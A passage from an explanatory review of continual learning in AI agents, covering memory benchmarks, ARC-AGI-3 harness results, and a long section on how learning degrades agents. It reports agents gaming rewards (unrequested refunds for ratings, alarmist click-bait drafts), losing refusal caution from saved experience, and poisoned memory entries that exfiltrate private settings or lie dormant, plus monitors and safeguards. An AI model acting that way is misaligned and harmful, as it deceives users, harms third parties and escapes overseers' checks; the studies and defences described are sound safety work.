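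Whether a lesson helps depends on the tasks that follow. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) built two kinds of task series in coding, research and language reasoning. In the first kind, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones, while in the second such reuse is not guaranteed. Memory systems differed clearly in how well they learned new things on the first kind, but hardly at all on the second. On the second kind and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse.

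This helps explain the large gains in *ContinualSkillBench*, such as the 0.235 that GPT-5.3-Codex gained on healthcare tasks. Guan and colleagues ordered the 100 tasks in each area partly by how well one task's skills could serve the next. Even so, they report that the gains varied a lot between models and areas. The *Continual Learning Exam* also connects its tasks, in 120 series of five different office assignments that share useful knowledge. Such series show what an agent can learn under good conditions, but an ordinary week of office work may contain far fewer connections between tasks.

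### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game while playing it

An agent can also be good at learning without carrying anything from one environment to another. ARC-AGI-3 places models in small turn-based games with no instructions. The model has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach that goal over several levels. For each level, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* sets a human baseline, the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Taking fewer actions indicates faster learning, since the player gains experience with every action.

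GPT-6 Astra's result changed greatly with the choice of harness, even though the model's weights were the same. In the standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries those notes through the game. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's own tools to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
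|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The model needed little extra thinking to do well when its reasoning was preserved. Otherwise it had to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes, and even maximum effort recovered only part of the loss. At maximum effort, the adapted harness also cost less ($17,332 against $26,098), and Astra used fewer actions in it than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

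Frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness.

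These results show that models can now learn an unfamiliar game within a single run, but not that playing one game makes them better at the next. When an agent keeps notes between runs of a game, the test only measures improvement on a task it has already seen. Lenton and colleagues mention a harness that keeps such notes and has nearly solved the public games, but nobody has tested it on other games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many jobs lack.

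### Lessons in a new environment

There is less evidence about entirely new environments. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested whether memories from some kinds of programming help an agent with others. The tests ran GPT-5-mini on six benchmarks, from short programming exercises to scientific code and machine-learning research. Among the forms of memory compared, general insights led to the highest average success rate. A full record of commands is more specific to the project it came from, so an agent working on another project has to pick out the useful parts.

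An agent's learning can help more on new tasks than in new environments. *CLIN*, an early agent from 2023, kept notes about causes and effects in the science simulation ScienceWorld. These notes raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks. How much an agent can reuse matters more than whether a benchmark's label for the task is "new". Our coding agent may do better in another team's repository than on an unfamiliar job in its own, if both teams generate their files in the same way.

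An agent that reuses its lessons on every kind of task can lose the benefit of saving them. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agents on several recurring kinds of code repair, checking each new skill by running code before saving it. They compared one shared pool of skills with a system that retrieved skills only for the kind of task that had produced them. With the same skills available to both, restricting retrieval raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. Across 27 random task orders, the restricted system scored 0.063 higher than the shared pool and 0.055 higher than an agent that saved nothing new. The shared pool therefore did slightly worse than saving nothing new, although every skill in it had passed its checks. However, restricting retrieval prevents transfer between kinds of task, so it makes most sense where lessons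 from one kind are likely to mislead the agent on another.

### What a missing reset baseline hides

The hypothetical Agent A in the first section had rising scores but a gain of zero. An agent can also benefit from its memory without showing any improvement over time. In Continual-ARC, agents that could not learn spent more on returning puzzles than on first visits, because the returning instances happened to be harder. The difference was 3 percentage points with Qwen3.5-9B and 16 with GPT-6 Luna at medium effort. If an agent with memory had spent the same on both, it would have appeared not to learn, even though its memory had saved up to 16 points.

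A reset baseline can also mislead when the agent does unusually badly without its memory. Qwen played worse in prime-agent than outside it, partly because many of its replies contained no action that the harness could read. Learning to write valid replies would then count as a large gain, so Lenton and colleagues also report how the bare model performs. Gain and score both matter because they can rank agents differently. On Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad captured 18.2% of its possible gain, a larger share than GPT-5.4 with a notepad, but scored lower.

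Reports about products rarely include either comparison. monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, a personal blog post about Anthropic's launch announcement, highlights a claim that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8. That ratio could mean a gain of 3 points instead of 1, or 30 instead of 10, and it doesn't show how similar the tasks were. Anthropic's announcement also includes feedback from customers who ran their own tests before release. Customers know their own work better than benchmark designers do, but a company is more likely to publish its successes, and users may also get better at giving instructions over the same weeks.

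By contrast, Kumar found that dreaming added nothing over searchable logs, but that finding also came from a vendor. Cursor's test of its coding agent is more convincing field evidence because it compared two groups of live users over the same period. However, it measured the effect of a shared update rather than one user's memory. A company could test memory the same way by turning it off for a random group of users and comparing how often each group has to repeat a correction.

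### Why studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they differ in how closely the new tasks resembled earlier ones and in what kind of lesson the agent had to learn. Replaying past attempts beat weight updates in the Apple and UC San Diego study, where later tasks shared tools, files and documentation with earlier ones. The unseen puzzles in Continual-ARC had no shared details like these to look up, so the agent had to get better at solving puzzles, and weight training helped more. The source of the training also mattered. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts gave moderate gains in the first study and failed in the second, where the successful method relied on a stronger teacher.

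Studies also measure success in different ways. Continual-ARC penalizes agents for using feedback, so an agent can improve its score by solving the same puzzles with fewer demonstrations. A test that counts only solved puzzles would miss this improvement. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests agents on a series of machine-learning research projects and separately measures how earlier experience changes their starting point, exploration and final result. An agent might begin a project with a better model but finish with no better a result than an agent without earlier experience.

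Results also become outdated quickly. In late November 2026, the newest model on Continual Learning Bench's leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had already reported gains from memory for the newer Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's database task. Results on EBR-bench went from no measurable learning to a gain of five objectives in about three months. However, newer models do not reliably save useful information. For example, with the harnesses' standard prompts, GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing useful for its later sessions in Continual-ARC.

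## When adaptation makes an agent worse

An agent that learns the wrong lesson can end up worse than when it was deployed. This often happens because the agent learns from a signal, such as a rating or a passed test, that only approximates what people want. If the agent can improve the signal without doing better work, it may learn to do that, for example by flattering users, copying cheating or skipping checks. Agents can also lose some of their caution when they practise only harmless tasks.

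### Improving the score while doing harm

Reward hacking is best known from training, where an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring tricks more likely. An agent with frozen weights can also hack its reward if it sees its score and tries again, because the score enters its context. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. The agent may refine a single output or the policy it uses for a whole class of tasks.

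Suppose the agent in our repository also writes announcements of new releases and can see how many people click on them. With invented numbers, three drafts of one announcement might do as follows:

| Draft | Clicks | Needless support requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 2.3 renames a field on the login page" | 100 | 0 |
| "Version 2.3 changes how you log in" | 250 | 10 |
| "Your login may stop working today" | 700 | 90 |

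The agent never sees the support requests, so by its only measure the third draft is the best.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give an example of a refined policy. A customer service agent notices that refunds tend to precede high ratings, and starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for one. Suppose a refund costs $40 and earns an average rating of 4.8, while other help earns 4.0:

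| Customers who get a refund | Average rating | Refund cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.04 | $2 |
| 30% | 4.24 | $12 |
| 80% | 4.64 | $32 |

The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. In the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned the wrong lesson.

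They also gave seven models hand-written records in which a harmful or wasteful action had received the best feedback. In one case, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models chose such actions in 71.8% of cases on average with these records in their context, and never without them. The records were designed to mislead, so the result shows how strongly models follow a bad record but not how often ordinary work produces one.

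### Losing caution through practice

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. In one of their tests, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised what it had learned from three rounds of fixing software bugs. With these summaries in its context, the agent's refusal rate for requests to write harmful software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

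Changing the order of an agent's steps had a similar effect. An automatic search for the workflow that best solved programming exercises selected one in which the agent writes three solutions and chooses between them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% with this workflow, although it looks harmless. The selection step favored detailed solutions, so it could pick working harmful software over a harmless imitation.

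Agents also wrote tools for one task and reused them in another where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of these second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was faulty in 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, so reuse isn't the only cause. An agent that wrote a new tool each time might make the same mistakes.

The coding agent's memory also made its context longer, and a longer context might by itself make a model less cautious. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with agents that used ReasoningBank to save strategies from harmless web tasks, then received harmful requests. In a control condition, extra instructions of the same length replaced the saved strategies. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

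| Model | No experience | Saved experience | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience therefore mattered much more than its length. According to the paper, successful work teaches an agent how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. Retrieving more entries made the problem worse, even though every entry was harmless.

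Some of the decline in safety comes from a gain in ability. In a household simulation, experience turned some safe responses into unsafe ones. In 18% to 39% of the cases inspected, depending on the model, this happened mainly because the experience had taught the agent the right output format. In these cases, the agent had previously been safe only because it could not complete the task.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents that had learned only from harmless tasks caused harm in just 1.5% of later tasks. Those later tasks were ordinary requests, whereas Zhao, Zhang and colleagues made harmful ones, so the two results need not conflict. Harmless practice seems to make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request, but much less likely to do harm when nobody asks for it.

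### How one bad entry reaches many sessions

When Mao and colleagues mixed malicious tasks into the agents' experience, harm in later ordinary tasks rose to 13.1%. In their example, an agent saves a useful procedure for setting up a code repository, but one step sends private settings to an outside address. Weeks later, somebody asks for a standard setup. The new request contains no malicious instruction, but the agent follows the saved procedure and sends the settings.

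For a bad entry to cause harm, the agent has to save it, retrieve it and follow it. If the agent retrieves the entry in a share $r$ of $N$ later sessions and follows it in a share $f$ of those, the expected number of affected sessions is

$$N \, r \, f.$$

Suppose $N$ is 1,000 sessions. If the agent retrieves the entry in 10% of them and follows it half the time, it follows the entry in 50 sessions. In a shared store, $N$ also includes every colleague's sessions.

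Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations and retrieved them in 19, and the skills caused harm in a new session in 15. In the two combinations studied more closely, later harm rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after three malicious tasks, but only to 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting figure is puzzling because agents that saved no skills caused almost no harm, so the size of the first increase is uncertain.

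False memory entries can look harmless. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filled agents' memories with correct entries and mostly accurate ones that left out a warning or generalised too far. For example, a note that coffee once relieved a headache can lead an agent to recommend coffee to someone who should avoid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice on 27.3% of the first questions without this memory and on 67.0% with it.

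Biased feedback made the agents worse. Nine models answered three rounds of related questions, with each answer saved for the next round. Their average rate of unsafe advice stayed at about 76%. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the rate rose from 76% to 86%. The evidence against memory is much weaker on a second set of tasks, which involved tools such as email, because the two models tested without memory failed about as often as they did with it.

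A bad entry can also lie unused for a long time. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) found that some models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stored a planted rule but acted on it only when a user later asked them to send something. Several Claude models saved a warning about the rule instead. If an evaluator tests an agent while the entry is unused, the agent will appear safe.

### Why tests before release go out of date

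A developer normally tests an agent with an empty memory. After a few months of use, the agent has the same weights but also hundreds of notes that did not exist during the test, so the test results become less valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this "evidence decay" and also lists changed tools and new kinds of work as causes. People may also be slow to notice a problem, since some agents now start and act on their own. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that keep information between runs and act without direct supervision.

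Counting an agent's mistakes over time does not show whether memory caused them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) ran email agents on the mailbox of an Enron employee as the company approached collapse. Agents with and without memory accumulated violations, such as revealing confidential information, because the emails became more sensitive.

The researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 tasks and ran the same 40 test requests on each copy. The agent could not save anything from the tests, so it could not learn them. The researchers counted a failure against the memory only if the same model handled the request safely without it. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed between 10% and 20% for one that kept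 mainly recent material.

All the stored experience was harmless. In one example, the agent retrieves and reveals a diabetic patient's records while answering another diabetic patient's question. The researchers chose test requests of kinds that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are much higher than an office should expect. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose.

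An agent that fails a share $p$ of such requests has a $(1-p)^{40}$ chance of passing all 40 tests, which is still 5% at a failure rate of 7.2%. A perfect result therefore can't rule out a failure in one of every fourteen requests. If an agent fails 10% of the time, its result on 40 tests typically varies by about 5 percentage points from run to run by chance alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes repeating test runs before deployment to measure this normal variation, so that evaluators can later recognise a change that exceeds it.

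The tests must also measure safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that evidence of improved ability is not evidence of safety. In the study by Mao and colleagues, learning raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17.

### What the safeguards achieve and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent to rely less on its memory. When Shao and colleagues described memories as references instead of rules, harmful choices based on misleading records fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%. The instruction adds no delay, but it makes the agent rely less on good lessons too.

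Reviewing lessons before the agent saves them is more thorough. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, in which one model looks for unsafe steps in each new skill and another deletes or narrows them. It also ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent retrieves them, and retires those linked to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks. The table gives percentages for a new session of ordinary tasks, averaged over two learning methods.

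| Safeguard | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm done | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Check for usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw, which applies fixed security rules | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

An agent that saved no skills completed about 24% of these tasks, according to a second judge model. SafeEvolve therefore removed a little under half of the agent's gain from learning. Each row covers 150 task runs, so the harm rates for the last three safeguards correspond to seven, six and eight harmful runs. These counts are too close to show which safeguard is safest, and SecureClaw reduced task completion much less. Most of SafeEvolve's reduction came from retiring skills. Without that step, task completion rose from 40.7% to 60.7% and harm from 4.0% to 5.3%.

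If a person has to approve each lesson, the agent also can't use it until that person has read it. StepLearn's trial period similarly delays lasting lessons.

Agents can also correct bad entries when they find them. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for rewriting memories, and the rate of unsafe advice on the first round of questions fell from 76% to 38%. Safety instructions alone reduced it to 56%. The agents with the tool could also search the web, which probably accounts for some of the difference. On tasks involving email and other tools, where they could not search, the rate fell only from 76% to 69%. Each correction takes extra steps, and an agent may wrongly change a true entry.

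Saving examples of refusals is another way to balance a memory full of completed tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that this limited the rise in harmful behaviour even when the memory also contained completed harmful tasks. But the agents refused or failed more harmless tasks, so they lost some of the benefit of learning.

Recording where each note came from hardly slows learning, and it helps a team find other notes from the same source. The record is more useful if it also includes what happened after each use. When Mao and colleagues stopped SafeEvolve from linking harmful outcomes to the skills behind them, harm on ordinary tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.

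Version history lets a team restore an earlier version of an agent's memory. If the team finds a bad note from day 40 on day 60, restoring the whole store to its state before the note deletes 20 days of lessons. Removing only the note keeps those lessons, but some of them may repeat its mistake. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers rollback but gives no figures for how well it restores earlier behaviour.

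Repeated tests add a more predictable amount of work. Running 40 tests after every 200 tasks adds 20% to the number of runs. The team can reuse the results from tests without memory until the model changes. Blocking new notes until they pass the tests may delay a useful lesson by up to 200 tasks, but using them right away may let a bad note do harm for just as long.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that acts sooner, checking the request and the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in the two simulated offices, but judging from their published scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. Each alarm makes the agent work without some or all of its memory, or wait for someone to check the request.

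Limiting what an agent may change or retrieve prevents some errors entirely. For example, making instructions read-only stops an agent from damaging them, but also from correcting them. Keeping only recent records reduced the rise in violations in the simulated offices, but it also makes an agent forget useful older lessons.

### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not.

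According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a feedback loop can arise when an agent ranks applicants from one university highly, managers hire mostly from the top of the list, and the agent treats those hires as evidence that the university produces the best candidates, even though its own biased ranking helped cause them.

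After a substantial modification, the provider must repeat the official assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Changes through learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

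This works well for a system that adjusts a few settings within known limits, but it is harder to apply to an agent that saves notes in ordinary language. A provider can specify that the agent may save hiring managers' preferences, but can't list every preference it will save or test every combination. The rule gives providers a reason to restrict what an agent can learn, because they can then describe the possible changes in advance.

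These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's website still shows the older text, so the current rule on planned changes may differ from it in detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the rules for monitoring systems after release have changed too.

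### The case for notes in plain text

Developers still have good reason to give agents memory despite these dangers, because an agent without it keeps repeating its mistakes. In Anthropic's announcement of its memory product, the Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer errors on the first attempt. This is a customer's figure in a vendor's announcement, but controlled studies have also found gains.

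Learning stored as plain-text notes is the easiest kind to reverse. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with misleading records, removing the memory eliminated the harmful choices. Changed weights were harder to repair. One model had become less safe after training on tasks it had generated, and extra safety training raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Being able to inspect an agent's notes helps less than it first appears. In Mao and colleagues' study, a judge model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer. Most learning methods averaged about 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the medical example, both patients' records were accurate, and the harm came from using one patient's record to answer the other patient. A reviewer reading the notes one at a time would have approved them all, so teams also need to test how the agent behaves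 with its notes in place.
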